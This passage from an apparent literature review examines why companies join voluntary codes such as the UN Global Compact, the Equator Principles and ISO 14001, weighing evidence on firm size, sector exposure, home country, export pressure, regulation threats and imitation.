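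### Large but little known, small but famous

The three explanations lead to the same prediction for large, famous firms and for small, obscure ones, but to different predictions for firms that are only large or only well known.

| Why large firms join | A large but little-known firm | A small but famous firm |
|---|---|---|
| People watch them | Has little reason to join | Should join |
| They can afford the work | Should join | Should often stay out |
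| Organisers recruit them | Should join if organisers look for size, or if it sells to the UN | Should join if organisers look for famous names |

Fame does not seem to make large firms more likely to join. Of the 228 companies in Bicho's sample that adopted the GRI framework, 184 owned none of the 100 most valuable brands, and owning one did not raise the odds of adoption once she adjusted for other traits. This is only a rough test, because an oil company or a bank can be very well known, or notorious, without owning such a brand. Still, a large company without a household name seems fairly likely to join, especially if it already publishes detailed environmental figures or supplies the UN, and less likely if it has been selective about what it publishes.

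There is almost no evidence on small but famous firms. The companies Bicho studied were all among the largest in the world or in emerging markets, and Kayser and colleagues would classify a small famous firm as having low visibility because its sales are low. A proper test would measure general press coverage and size separately, using data from before each firm decided whether to join, and would include enough firms that rank high on one measure and low on the other.

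All three explanations fit small firms from developing countries poorly. Most are neither well known nor rich, and a founder looking for 1,000 major companies would not have contacted them. They may join more because of their foreign customers.

On balance the evidence favours capacity to report and recruitment over fame. I would not put it more strongly than that.

### Boards and owners

In the Compact's early years, a letter of commitment typically needed board approval, so the board's make-up could plausibly affect the decision. Pinheiro, do Prado and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,773 companies in *Exploring the United Nations Global Compact adoption in a multi‐level perspective*. They drew on upper echelons theory, the idea that a company's choices reflect the experience and values of the people at the top. Companies were more likely to belong to the Compact if they had larger boards,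 were larger themselves, or were in countries with a particular type of capitalism.

Pinheiro and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that directors with more varied backgrounds pay more attention to social and environmental issues. But a larger board is not necessarily more varied. A board of twelve retired bankers is less varied than a board of six people from different professions. Large companies also tend to have large boards, so if the measure of company size is imperfect, board size may pick up some of the effect of company size.

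*Determinants of UNGC Adoption* looks at composition more directly and finds that companies with more diverse boards, and with more independent ones, were more likely to be members. Independent directors are those without close ties to the company's management. This is some evidence that the mix of directors matters, but it is limited because the paper is a student thesis and there is only one result on each trait. Large investors may also explain the link. They often ask companies to appoint independent directors, and they may ask the same companies to join the Compact. In that case, the new directors would have had no influence on the decision to join.

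Researchers have studied shareholders less. Orzes and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Perez-Batres and colleagues in which European and Latin American firms listed on the New York Stock Exchange were more likely to join than firms that were not. They suggest that listed firms follow the behaviour of others on the same exchange, though pressure from investors would also fit. Boston College's research brief reports that the effectiveness of membership depends on who owns the firm, but this concerns conduct after signing. Little is known about whether family firms, state-owned companies or founder-owned start-ups are more or less likely to sign, because the Forbes list and the Trucost data cover only publicly traded companies.

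## Why some sectors join more than others

Sector exposure combines the harm an industry is known for with how easily outsiders can punish its firms for that harm. It differs from the visibility of a single firm. A little-known mining company is still highly exposed, because people associate mining with polluted rivers and a government can refuse the company a permit. A famous piano maker has little sector exposure. Since a firm's fame is a poor predictor of whether it joins a code, its industry's reputation may explain more than its own.

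### The shared-reputation argument

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery, and that any one of them can damage it for the rest. Their argument has four steps:

1. Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones in the same industry.
2. One firm's accident therefore costs its competitors money too.
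3. A common code reduces this shared cost.
4. Firms join the code to get that benefit.

The claim that outsiders lump firms together has reasonable support. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that competitors tend to use similar technology and practices, that judging each firm separately takes expertise and money, and that people remember extreme events best. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%. Activists have also attacked Nike and Starbucks over working conditions that were no worse than their rivals'. But those activists singled out particular companies, so they could tell firms apart by name, even if not by conduct.

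An accident at one chemical firm lowers its competitors' share prices. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They tracked the shares of other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735, for five days after each accident. An average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, and by about 1.1% in the years after it.

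However, share prices do not show what investors were thinking. Investors may have expected the public to blame every chemical firm, or expected stricter regulation. They may also have learned something true about a process that several firms used, in which case they were not mistaking good firms for bad ones.

After the chemical industry's trade association introduced its own code, Responsible Care, in 1989, accidents at one firm caused negligible losses to others. This was because accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal and found no sign of it, but this evidence covers only one code in one industry.

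A shared benefit does much less to explain why an individual firm joins. Members of the chemical code were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident, so a firm could stay out and still get the same benefit. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) nevertheless found, from ten years of data on chemical firms, that firms seemed to take part to keep a generally useful programme going. It found less support for the club explanation, which predicts that firms join for a benefit reserved for members.

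Joining to reduce an industry's shared losses makes more sense for some firms than for others. If one more member reduces those losses by $10 million, a firm with a fifth of the industry saves $2 million, which may well exceed the cost of joining, while a firm with a thousandth of it saves $10,000. If firms join for this reason, we would expect members to be large firms and firms that do most of their business in the exposed industry. Barnett and King's data fit this, since members had more assets and made a larger share of their sales in chemicals than non-members.

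Distrust can also stop a code from forming. After a sweatshop was discovered in El Monte, California, in 1995, some of the state's clothing firms tried to set up an anti-sweatshop alliance with their main competitors. According to Yue and Ingram, the attempts failed because the competitors suspected a commercial trick.

### What the Equator Principles ask of banks

The best-studied code for a single exposed sector is the Equator Principles, which cover project finance. In project finance, banks lend to one large project, such as a dam, mine or pipeline, and are repaid from that project's own revenue. If protesters stop the project, the banks may lose their money.

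In *Bankieren met principes*, Dam and Scholtens (2008) trace the code to the late 1990s, when environmental groups criticised the Dutch bank ABN Amro over a mine in Papua New Guinea that had badly polluted the water. Its bankers raised the lack of guidelines with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that finances private business. Other banks joined the discussions, and ten banks launched the principles in June 2003.

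According to the official Equator Principles website, the code now applies to project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million, and to some other large loans. A member bank sorts each project into category A, B or C by how much harm it could do. For the two riskier categories, A and B, the borrower has to assess the environmental and social effects and plan how to manage them, and the bank writes the plan into the loan contract. Projects in poorer countries have to meet the IFC's standards, while those in most rich countries mainly follow local law. The bank promises not to lend if the client will not or cannot comply.

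Members also report every year and undergo an independent review at least every three years. According to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page, the office that administers the code does not verify the reports. Membership costs only £7,500 for 2026, according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* page. The environmental checks cost more, but for a typical project they cost a small fraction of the bank's fee for arranging the loan.

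### Which banks joined

BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) counted 126 members of the code in June 2026, down from 138 before a group of mostly American banks left. BankTrack is a network of NGOs that campaigns against harmful lending.

*Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) identified 761 banks that had arranged project loans between 2003 and 2014. Only 60 of them, or 8%, had joined the Equator Principles by the end of that period. Yet Dam and Scholtens estimated in 2008 that the roughly 60 members at the time provided about 80% of project finance in developing countries by value. Some large lenders had still not joined, including BNP Paribas and Japan's state-owned JBIC.

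*Banking on the equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared banks that had adopted the Equator Principles with other project lenders and found that the adopters were significantly larger and had different social and environmental policies. Their 2008 article gives the averages and uses a comparison group of just over fifty institutions.

| | Members | Non-members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
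| Employees | 95,295 | 36,195 | Yes |
| Total assets | $666 billion | $305 billion | Yes |
| Return on equity | 12.6% | 13.8% | No |
| Environmental policy score | 0.73 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Corporate governance score | 0.50 | 0.34 | No |

These are simple averages with no adjustment for size, so the better environmental scores may be partly because large banks have more staff to write policies. The averages also don't show whether the policies came before or after membership. A later master's thesis, *The Equator Principles* (Bašić 2016), again found that members were larger, and that share prices rose on average when a bank announced it was joining, except among banks with more than $1 trillion in assets. Scholtens and Dam had found only that shareholders did not react badly.

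Contreras and colleagues come closest to testing sector exposure, because banks in the same business differ in how many notorious projects they have funded. They recorded whether each bank had financed a project on BankTrack's public list of "dodgy deals" in the previous year. Using a Cox model, they estimated that a bank with an average market share joined at a 67% higher rate if it had financed such a project.

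Funding a listed project had less effect on whether larger banks joined. It made almost no difference for a bank with a market share of about 1.5%, one percentage point above the average. Contreras and colleagues suggest that the largest lenders already have good reputations and would lose more business by becoming selective. This fits poorly with the idea that big firms join codes because they fear activists, although the big banks were more likely to join in the first place.

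The 67% figure is also fragile. When the researchers used only the roughly half of their data that covered banks' profits and assets, the estimates were positive in all nine versions of the model but statistically significant in only one. The measure records what a bank funded, so it cannot separate the effect of a campaign from the effect of doing riskier business.

Some banks seem to have stayed out because they were exposed to criticism. *Banking on responsibility*, a report on the principles, found that some non-members were sceptical of the code and others were reluctant to look like hypocrites. Kayser and colleagues similarly found that firms that disclose selectively avoid the Global Compact.

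How banks work together also matters. Several banks usually share a project loan, and a member that arranges one with a non-member may have to do the environmental checks alone, so it has a reason to press its regular partners to join. Contreras and colleagues measured this pressure by the share of a member's loans that it arranged with a particular bank. Their model put the adoption rate after 12 years at 55% for banks under strong pressure and 40% for those under weak pressure. Both figures are far above the actual 8%, probably because the data count a bank once for each partner, so busy lenders appear many times. The data also show only which banks lent together, not whether one asked another to join.

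Banks that depended heavily on one member for their deals were, surprisingly, less likely to join. Their modelled adoption rate was 30%, against 65% for banks with more varied partners. Contreras and colleagues suggest that dependent banks could learn the standards from their partner and still lend to other projects without following them. But banks that depended on a non-member also joined less, so the measure of dependence may mostly identify small lenders with few deals.

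### Mining, consumer brands and firms that sell to other firms

Industries with bad reputations are not all easy to punish in the same way.

| Sector | Harm it is known for | How outsiders can punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and oil | Spills, polluted water, damage to local communities | Refusing permits, blocking sites, pressing lenders |
| Clothing, shoes and coffee | Bad working conditions at suppliers | Boycotts and protests at shops |
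| Project-finance banks | Damage from the projects they fund | Campaigns against the bank or the project |
| Industrial chemicals | Accidents and toxic waste | Regulation, costlier insurance, demands from business customers |

The little evidence available suggests that boycotts are not the main reason firms join codes. If they were, consumer brands should join more readily than mining companies, whose customers are mostly other businesses. But Bicho found no detectable effect of owning a top brand, and Kayser and colleagues found that heavier polluters were more likely to join, though neither result is a clean test.

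Banks and chemical makers also show that an industry can develop a code without selling its main product to the public. Pressure may come from insurers or investors rather than shoppers. Barnett and King quote a 1985 account in which insurance underwriters, after Bhopal, were ready to treat any business connected with chemicals as though it carried the same danger. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, an executive at the oil company Amoco complained that his company was being blamed for Exxon's mistake.

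Selling to other firms does not by itself expose an industry. A gearbox maker, for example, has no notorious harm to answer for and little reason to sign a code unless a large customer insists on it. Researchers have also mostly studied industries that produced a code, so cases like the California clothing firms, where exposure did not lead to one, are probably under-represented.

### Does the sector still matter after allowing for size and country?

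Exposed industries such as oil, mining and banking include a lot of very large firms, many of them from Europe and North America. Differences between sectors in how often firms join could therefore be due to firm size or home country.

The chemical industry offers some evidence that sector has a separate effect. Barnett and King found that firms in branches of the industry with more toxic emissions were more likely to belong to its trade association, controlling for their assets and how far they specialised in chemicals. All the firms had shares traded in the United States, so home country can explain little of the difference. But these are branches of one industry, and the code came with membership of the trade association, which firms also join to lobby or to meet customers.

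Bennie and colleagues' result for industry traits is still the most direct evidence that a firm's sector, and not just its size, affects whether it joins a code open to every industry. That result comes only from very large companies.

Studies of the Equator Principles show how much the rate of joining varies within an exposed sector, though they cannot be used to compare sectors. Contreras and colleagues estimate that, among banks that had not funded a listed project, a bank with twice the assets of another from the same region joined at about 1.5 times the rate.

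The effect of home region is harder to judge. Wright and Rwabizambuga (2006), in *Institutional pressures, corporate reputation and voluntary codes of conduct*, noted that most members were in Western Europe and North America. They attributed this to differences in the institutions around banks, such as the strength of regulation and of campaigning groups. In Contreras and colleagues' sample, 40 of the 60 members (67%) were from these two regions by 2014. But banks from these regions also made up about 65% of the sample's observations, which count a bank once a year for each partner it lent with. Much of the Western majority may therefore just reflect where active project lenders are based.

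Membership still varied by region outside the West. Middle Eastern banks made up about 15% of the observations but only two of the 60 members, while African banks made up 2% of the observations and six of the members. All of these banks were in the same exposed business, so sector exposure cannot explain why so few Middle Eastern banks joined.

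## Home country, export markets and governments

Four features of a country might affect whether its firms join a code: its domestic institutions, such as labour law, unions and civil society; its ties to international organisations; the markets its firms export to; and the likelihood that its government will regulate them. Rich democracies tend to combine strong institutions, many international ties and demanding customers, so researchers have trouble separating their effects. Most studies also count members per country instead of following individual firms, so they cannot show which firms responded to these influences.

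### Do codes replace strong institutions or reflect them?

Researchers disagree about whether weak or strong institutions make firms more likely to join a code. Some see codes as a substitute for weak institutions. Where the state does little to protect workers or the environment, firms have to make their own promises to reassure outsiders. Others think codes mirror strong institutions, because strict laws and active campaigners push firms to take on responsibilities, and firms that already obey strict laws give up less by joining.

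Researchers found some support for both when they compared 568 large companies from 18 developing countries. They searched company websites in 2014 and early 2015 for codes of conduct. These were the companies' own codes, so the results are about public commitments in general, not the decision to join an international code. Among the multinationals, 44% had published a code, compared with 7.5% of the companies that operated only at home, and the gap remained after adjusting for size, industry and region. Rates also varied widely by country. At least 80% of the companies from each of Brazil, Chile, Colombia, South Africa and Thailand had a code, but only eight of the 149 Chinese companies did. Many Chinese companies instead published a short statement of corporate values, which the researchers did not count.

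The researchers then checked how many of 15 common topics each multinational's code covered. Codes covered more topics in countries with weaker political institutions and less stable economies, as the substitute view predicts. But they also covered more in countries with more efficient labour markets, which fits the mirror view. "Efficient" here partly means that wages can change without much social disruption, so we can learn little from this result about unions or labour law. This part of the study also included only 15 countries.

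*Codes in Context*, the study of supplier factories by Toffel and colleagues (2014), reports that factories kept to their buyers' codes more often in countries that had strict labour laws and a free press and took an active part in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Adherence was also higher when the buyers were in countries with wealthy, socially conscious consumers. An earlier version of the paper, *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, linked adherence to NGO activity as well.

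These factories did not choose their codes, so the study cannot show why firms join codes. It is evidence against the idea that private codes work best where the state is absent. But buyers' codes and national laws often require the same things, so a factory that obeys a strict law on working hours will meet much of a buyer's code even if its managers ignore the code. Altura and colleagues found that strong labour institutions at home were critical to starting the spread of supply-chain codes, which also fits the mirror view.

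Democracy has no consistent effect on how many companies join the Global Compact. *The Global Expansion of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Lim 2012), a doctoral thesis, examined 99 countries from 2000 to 2007. It found no clear link between democracy and the number of members in the 72 developing countries. In the 27 developed countries, each extra point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with about 73% fewer members. This is implausibly large for a real effect. Most developed countries score at or near the top of the scale, so a few with lower scores, such as Turkey and Mexico, may have produced the result.

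National institutions also cannot explain why firms from the same country behave differently. In *Patterns and Explanations of Corporate Voluntary Norm Compliance*, Schwindenhammer (2013) compared how five of Germany's largest companies, chosen as extreme cases, used the Global Reporting Initiative's (GRI) guidelines. After interviewing company representatives, she concluded that full use depended on one necessary condition and eight other significant ones. The study identifies nine conditions from only five companies, so it is better at suggesting causes than testing them.

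### Ties to international organisations

Lim mainly tested whether countries with more international ties had more firms in such codes. For each country and year, he counted memberships in international NGOs and ratifications of treaties on human rights, labour and the environment. He compared these counts with four outcomes: whether the Global Compact had formally launched in the country, how many companies belonged to it, how many failed to submit its yearly report, and how many used the GRI's guidelines. He measured all his predictors a year before the outcomes.

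Countries with twice as many NGO memberships had about 2.7 times as many companies in the Compact and about five times as many using the GRI. Ratifying more treaties had no detectable effect on Compact membership and was associated with fewer GRI users. Lim concluded that pressure to join reaches companies mainly through NGOs rather than governments.

In *From norms to programs*, Berliner and Prakash (2012) found that ties to intergovernmental organisations encouraged firms to join the UN Global Compact, while ties to international NGOs discouraged them. Berliner and Prakash argue that both kinds of organisation support corporate responsibility but disagree about whether the Compact promotes it adequately. If local campaigners think the Compact is too weak, a firm gets little credit for joining and may be accused of bluewash, or using its association with the UN to look responsible.

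The conflict may partly come from how Lim adjusted for country size. He controlled for income per head and the number of listed companies, but not for population or total output. A big economy has more citizens to join NGOs and more firms to join the Compact, so some of the NGO effect he found may be due to country size.

If NGOs object to the Compact because it is weak, they should have a more positive effect on the uptake of more demanding codes. Across all 99 countries, Lim finds a larger NGO effect on GRI reporting than on Compact membership, but in the developed countries alone the effect is very large for the Compact and undetectable for the GRI. Research on ISO 14001, the certified environmental management standard, fits the argument better. In *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes*, Potoski and Prakash (2004) found that countries with more NGO memberships had more certified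 sites. They report no significant effect of intergovernmental memberships, but their printed figures (a coefficient of −0.703 with a standard error of 0.250) would normally count as a significant negative effect, so there may be a misprint.

On balance, the evidence does not settle whether NGO ties help or hurt the Compact.

In one of Lim's strongest results, a country had about 5.5 times as many member companies in the year after a national launch of the Compact as otherwise similar countries, and about 6.5 times as many that failed to report. Lim treats a launch as a sign that the government endorses the Compact. But local organisers usually set up a network at the same time, and they may recruit firms themselves. They are also likely to choose countries where companies have already shown interest.

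### How exports carry a standard abroad

ISO 14001 is useful for studying trade because each certificate belongs to a particular site and the standard's publisher counts certificates by country. More than 220,000 sites were certified by the end of 2009. Certification can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site, so a firm needs a reason to pay for it.

Foreign customers can give a firm a reason to get certified. A buyer in Germany cannot easily see how a factory in Paraguay handles its waste, and may be criticised if the factory pollutes a river. If the buyer knows ISO 14001 from its own plants, it can ask the factory for a certificate, and the factory must choose between paying for one and risking the order. Ford and General Motors, for instance, announced that their main suppliers would have to be certified by 2003 or 2004, but by July 2003 only about a quarter of car suppliers in North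 America had complied.

To measure this pressure, researchers look at where a country's exports go and how common certificates are there. A typical formula for country *i* is

export pressure*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *N*ⱼ × (*X*ᵢⱼ / *X*ᵢ)

where *N*ⱼ is the number of certified sites in country *j*, *X*ᵢⱼ is the value of exports from *i* to *j*, and *X*ᵢ is the total value of *i*'s exports. Suppose a country sends half its exports to a market with 1,000 certificates and half to one with 100. Its score is 550. If it shifts its trade so that 80% goes to the first market, the score rises to 820, even though it exports no more than before.

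Potoski and Prakash used a similar measure for 59 countries. They ran a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely between countries, and adjusted for the size of the economy and for certificates under ISO 9000, an older quality management standard. The coefficient on export pressure was 0.304 (standard error 0.101). An increase in export pressure from one standard deviation below the average to one above was associated with 28.5 more certified sites, with the other variables held at their averages.

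That study used data from a single point in time, so it could not show that the export markets adopted the standard first. In *Racing to the Bottom*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and again found that trade encourages certification if a country's main export markets have adopted the standard. This bears on the debate about globalisation, because critics had argued that trade pushes countries to lower their environmental standards to compete.

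The effect seems to depend on conditions in the exporting country. Berliner and Prakash (2013) argue in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* that foreign buyers judge a factory partly by its country's reputation. Buyers may assume that a factory obeys the law if its country has clean, effective regulators, but expect a factory in a corrupt country to prove it. Berliner and Prakash tested this on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, using corruption as a stand-in for poor environmental enforcement. Their model compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of any national trait that didn't change.

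Export pressure increased certification only in the more corrupt countries. In a country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay in 2009, the same two-standard-deviation rise in pressure was associated with 3.3 more certified sites. The effect disappeared in countries with about as little corruption as Botswana, Slovenia or Uruguay. Pressure from the home countries of foreign investors had a smaller effect, at 1.7 more sites, and it faded at a higher level of corruption, about that of Brazil or Turkey. These increases are small, but the median country had only 18 certified sites. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for the worldwide growth of the standard, which could otherwise make certificates in a country and its export markets rise together by coincidence.

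Published studies may exaggerate the export effect, because journals prefer positive results. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) pooled 20 years of research and found substantial publication bias, but exporting still had an effect on certification after correcting for it. This makes exports one of the better-supported influences on whether firms adopt a code, at least when the code offers certification.

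The link is less reliable for codes that do not certify anybody. Lim measured the number of Compact members in each country's export markets. In developing countries, exporting to markets with many members was linked to use of the GRI guidelines but not to Compact membership. In developed countries it was the reverse. Lim and Tsutsui (2012), in *Globalization and commitment in corporate social responsibility*, also concluded that trade influenced companies in developing countries more than foreign investment did. The link with the Compact may be weak because a buyer learns little about a factory from its owner's letter to the UN, and more from a detailed report or an audited certificate.

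### Why American firms held back

American firms were slow to join the Global Compact and to adopt ISO 14001. In December 2001, according to Potoski and Prakash, Japan had 5,556 certified sites, the United Kingdom 2,534, Germany 1,260 and the United States 1,042. The American economy was about five times the size of Germany's. Potoski and Prakash found the low American uptake puzzling, because American companies had long complained about rigid environmental rules and ISO 14001 offered a more flexible approach.

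Potoski and Prakash think fear of lawsuits is one reason US firms hesitate to join ISO 14001. An ISO 14001 audit may uncover violations of the law. In some countries, the regulator can agree to overlook a violation that a firm finds and fixes itself. In the United States, environmental groups can challenge such leniency in court, so a firm cannot rely on it. Potoski and Prakash cite William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who reported that more than 70% of the agency's rulings had faced legal challenges.

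The study had no direct measure of environmental lawsuits, so it used the number of environmental law firms in each country instead. Each additional firm was associated with 0.5% fewer certified sites, which would mean about 40% fewer for a country with 100 more firms. This is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits, because environmental lawyers also advise on permits and property sales, and the United States probably has so many of them that it could account for much of the result by itself. In that case, the association would only reflect the fact that American firms were slow to certify.

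Because the Global Compact has no audit, the legal danger would come from the promise itself. A plaintiff could argue that a company misled the public by signing principles it did not follow. This worry was realistic, since in 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit that accused Nike of making false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. The Compact's signed letter to the Secretary-General and yearly report would give such plaintiffs more statements to challenge.

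Still, the papers that Orzes and colleagues reviewed proposed this explanation but did not test it, and others are at least as plausible. Many Americans distrust the UN, and Compact members promise to uphold collective bargaining, which many American employers resist. Some firms may also have seen too little benefit in joining. Elliott and Ko's study supports this last explanation, since more American firms joined once membership helped them get into a stock index. American courts had not become friendlier to companies in 2019, so the legal risk was not an absolute barrier for those firms.

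### Do firms join to keep the law away?

A voluntary code usually costs a firm less than a law. The firm may have helped write the code, and can leave it without paying a fine. Legislators may decide a law is unnecessary if they see that companies already follow a code. This suggests that firms will join when they expect regulation and think joining could prevent it. Annan appealed to a similar motive when he first offered business the Compact as an alternative to labour and environmental rules in trade agreements.

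Some political scientists argue that voluntary codes depend on firms believing that the state will regulate if they do nothing. They call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". Berliner and Prakash's results on exports suggest that a threat from a firm's own government is not essential, because foreign customers encouraged certification in corrupt countries, where that threat was probably least credible. A local threat may still help, since corrupt countries had fewer certificates overall. The foreign customers may also have been worried about regulation in their own countries.

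A firm benefits from a bill's defeat whether or not it signs the code, just as it benefits from its industry's shared reputation. The wish to prevent a law should therefore motivate signing most strongly in industries with a few large firms.

A more basic objection is that codes also spread where the law is already strict. Potoski and Prakash used managers' ratings of environmental regulations in different countries and found that a two-standard-deviation increase in strictness was associated with 142 more sites certified to ISO 14001, about five times the effect of export pressure. If firms certified mainly to prevent strict laws, those already subject to them should have had less reason to certify. Potoski and Prakash suggest that firms under strict laws already have most of the procedures the standard requires, so certification costs them little extra.

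In the same study, countries where regulators enforced the rules flexibly had 73 more certified sites. Regulators there may treat a firm more leniently if it can show that it polices itself, which is a reason to join even when no new law is expected. But the ratings for strictness and flexibility were highly correlated, at 0.75, so the model cannot separate their effects with much confidence.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because a government that has passed strict laws is also more likely to pass another. A firm in Germany may have both low certification costs and good reason to fear further regulation. Lim, Potoski and Prakash, and Berliner and Prakash measured treaties, existing regulations or corruption, but none recorded pending bills, so their results cannot show how much the threat of a new law matters.

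A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by tracking when firms join a code as a bill on the same subject moves through a legislature. However, firms might also join early to prepare for a law they cannot stop, and until the law passes, this would look the same as trying to prevent it.

| What happens to the bill | Firms want to prevent the law | Firms are preparing for the law | Strict law makes joining cheaper |
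|---|---|---|---|
| It gains serious support | More join | More join | Little change |
| It is defeated | Fewer join | Fewer join | Little change |
| It passes but is not yet in force | Fewer join | More join | More join only if they start to comply early |
| It takes effect | Fewer join | Fewer join | More join |

The comparison would need firms that the bill does not affect. Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size or to certain products, so a researcher could compare firms just above a size threshold with similar firms just below it. This would help to rule out a scandal as the reason firms joined. A factory fire, for example, may lead both to a bill and to a rush to join a code, but it should worry exempt firms as well. Officials may also ask the largest companies to join while a bill is under discussion, so the researcher would have to record those requests to separate firms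 that joined because they were asked from firms that joined because they feared the law.

Lobbying records could provide more direct evidence of motive. If companies join a code while legislators are debating a bill, then tell them that membership makes the bill unnecessary, the companies probably joined at least partly to forestall the bill.

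## Imitation, and why early and late joiners differ

Imitation pressure is the push to join a code because comparable firms have joined. A manager may know little about a code but assume that three competitors had good reasons to sign it, or worry that investors will ask why her company hasn't signed. Her decision counts as imitation only if she would have stayed out had the others stayed out. Many firms may also sign a code within a few months because a legislature has taken up a bill, which looks the same as imitation on a list of members.

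### Three things that look like imitation

A shock that hits many firms at once, such as a scandal or a new law, can make them all join even if none of them knows what the others are doing. The national launches of the Global Compact that Lim studied may have worked this way, since a launch brings publicity and recruiters to every firm in the country. Seven AI companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House on the same day in July 2023, so we can't tell from the timing who followed whom.

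A shared customer can have the same effect on a smaller group, such as the supplier factories that Toffel and colleagues studied. If ten factories in one town sew for the same brand, all ten may accept its code in the same season, even if no owner cares what the others do. If the owners were copying each other, nearby factories that sew for other brands should begin accepting the code too.

Firms may also learn from earlier members that a code is useful. De Paula Cidade Miranda describes a theory in which each firm gathers evidence from others in its network and joins once it has enough, though some firms need more than others. If the first members got only paperwork and hostile press, firms that learn from them would stay out, while firms that imitate would still be more likely to join as membership grew. Learning and imitation are hard to tell apart before the results are known, because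 a rival's decision to join is itself some evidence that the code is worth joining.

### Do firms join when their peers have joined?

De Paula Cidade Miranda measured peer adoption for her 4,580 listed companies as the share of sampled firms in the same country that belonged to the Global Compact in 2009, and as the share in the same industry worldwide. Both shares averaged about 14%.

Firms were much more likely to be members in 2010 if a larger share of the firms in their country or industry were members. In the fullest model, a share ten percentage points higher multiplied a firm's odds of membership by about 1.5 for country and 1.6 for industry. These differences would raise a firm's chance of membership from the sample average of 12.7% to about 18% and 19%, respectively.

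Countries differ from each other more than industries do. The standard deviation was 15 percentage points for the country share and seven for the industry share. A one-standard-deviation difference therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.9 for country and 1.4 for industry, so the larger figure for industry is misleading.

Peer adoption also helped identify members. Adding the two peer shares to her simplest model raised the proportion of members it identified from 2.4% to 31.7%. Adding variables for regulation, democracy, trade and government support for UN treaties instead of the peer shares raised it to 26.8%.

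The country share predicted membership in both rich and developing countries, but the industry share did so only in rich ones. De Paula Cidade Miranda suggests that firms in developing countries have weaker links to their industry abroad. The number of members in the wider region predicted joining when tested on its own, but not once she included the country and industry shares.

These results are weaker evidence of imitation than they look. Most firms that were members in 2010 had joined before 2009, and de Paula Cidade Miranda does not say that she left each firm out when calculating the share for its own group. If she didn't, a firm that had already joined would raise its own "peer" share by four percentage points in a country with 25 sampled firms. In the seven countries with only one sampled firm, that firm would be its own only peer.

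### The reflection problem

A better measure would leave out the firm itself, but it would still face a more basic difficulty, which the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which one is causing the other to move. Similarly, when many firms in a group join a code, they may be influencing one another, or each may be doing what it would have done anyway.

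Suppose that industries A and B have 100 firms each, and that 40 firms in A and 10 in B have joined a code. Let *o* be the share of firms that would join without any imitation, *s* the share that actually joins, and *b* the strength of imitation. If *b* is 0.5, every ten extra percentage points of members raise each firm's chance of joining by five points. Then

*s* = *o* + *bs*, so *s* = *o*/(1 − *b*)

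Three very different strengths of imitation fit the same observed numbers.

| Strength of imitation (*b*) | Would join anyway in A | Would join anyway in B | Members observed in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 40 and 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 40 and 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 40 and 10 |

A researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell which row is true. A regression does not help if it uses the same data for the firms and for their group averages. A simple linear regression of each firm's membership on its group's membership rate always gives a coefficient of exactly 1, even if the researcher sorted the firms into groups at random.

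The difference between the rows matters to anyone trying to spread a code. If organisers persuade ten firms in industry A that would not otherwise have joined, membership rises from 40 to 50 without imitation. With imitation, other firms follow, and membership rises to 60 if *b* is 0.5 and to 90 if *b* is 0.8. Recruiting a few prominent firms is therefore a much better strategy when imitation is strong.

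To get around the problem, researchers need something that leads some firms to join and could affect the others only through their example. The S&P index that Elliott and Ko studied might work. It gave large American companies a new reason to belong to the Global Compact, so a researcher could check whether smaller companies in the same industries, which could not enter the index, then joined too. The researcher would still have to account for large companies that may be customers of the smaller ones and ask them to sign.

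Data on timing also help if researchers measure peer adoption just before each firm's decision, because the firm's own joining cannot then have raised the rate among its peers. Firms could still be responding to a slow common influence, such as growing interest among investors in one country, that reaches some of them a year before others.

### Who joined early and who joined late

The table gives de Paula Cidade Miranda's results for firms that joined in different periods, converted to odds ratios for realistically sized differences between firms. Each column compares joiners with firms that never joined, adjusting for the other traits she measured.

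| Trait | Joined 2000–2003 | Joined 2004–2007 | Joined 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many employees | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| Oil, gas or mining company | 2.79 | 2.34 | 0.91 (not significant) |
| Based outside the EU but trades with it | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.19 (not significant) | 1.66 |
| Ten points more members in home country | 2.08 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| Ten points more members in industry | 2.24 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

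The first joiners were large and often in extractive industries. By 2008–2010 neither trait had a detectable effect on whether a firm joined. She got much the same results when she counted later joiners as outsiders until they joined, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing members only with firms that never joined.

Size may have mattered as much as before to firms' decisions, even though its measured effect faded. By 2008 many of the large firms that liked the Compact had already joined. The large firms still outside probably included many with reasons to stay out that the database did not record, such as a chief executive who distrusted the UN. A comparison among the remaining firms would then show a weaker effect of size.

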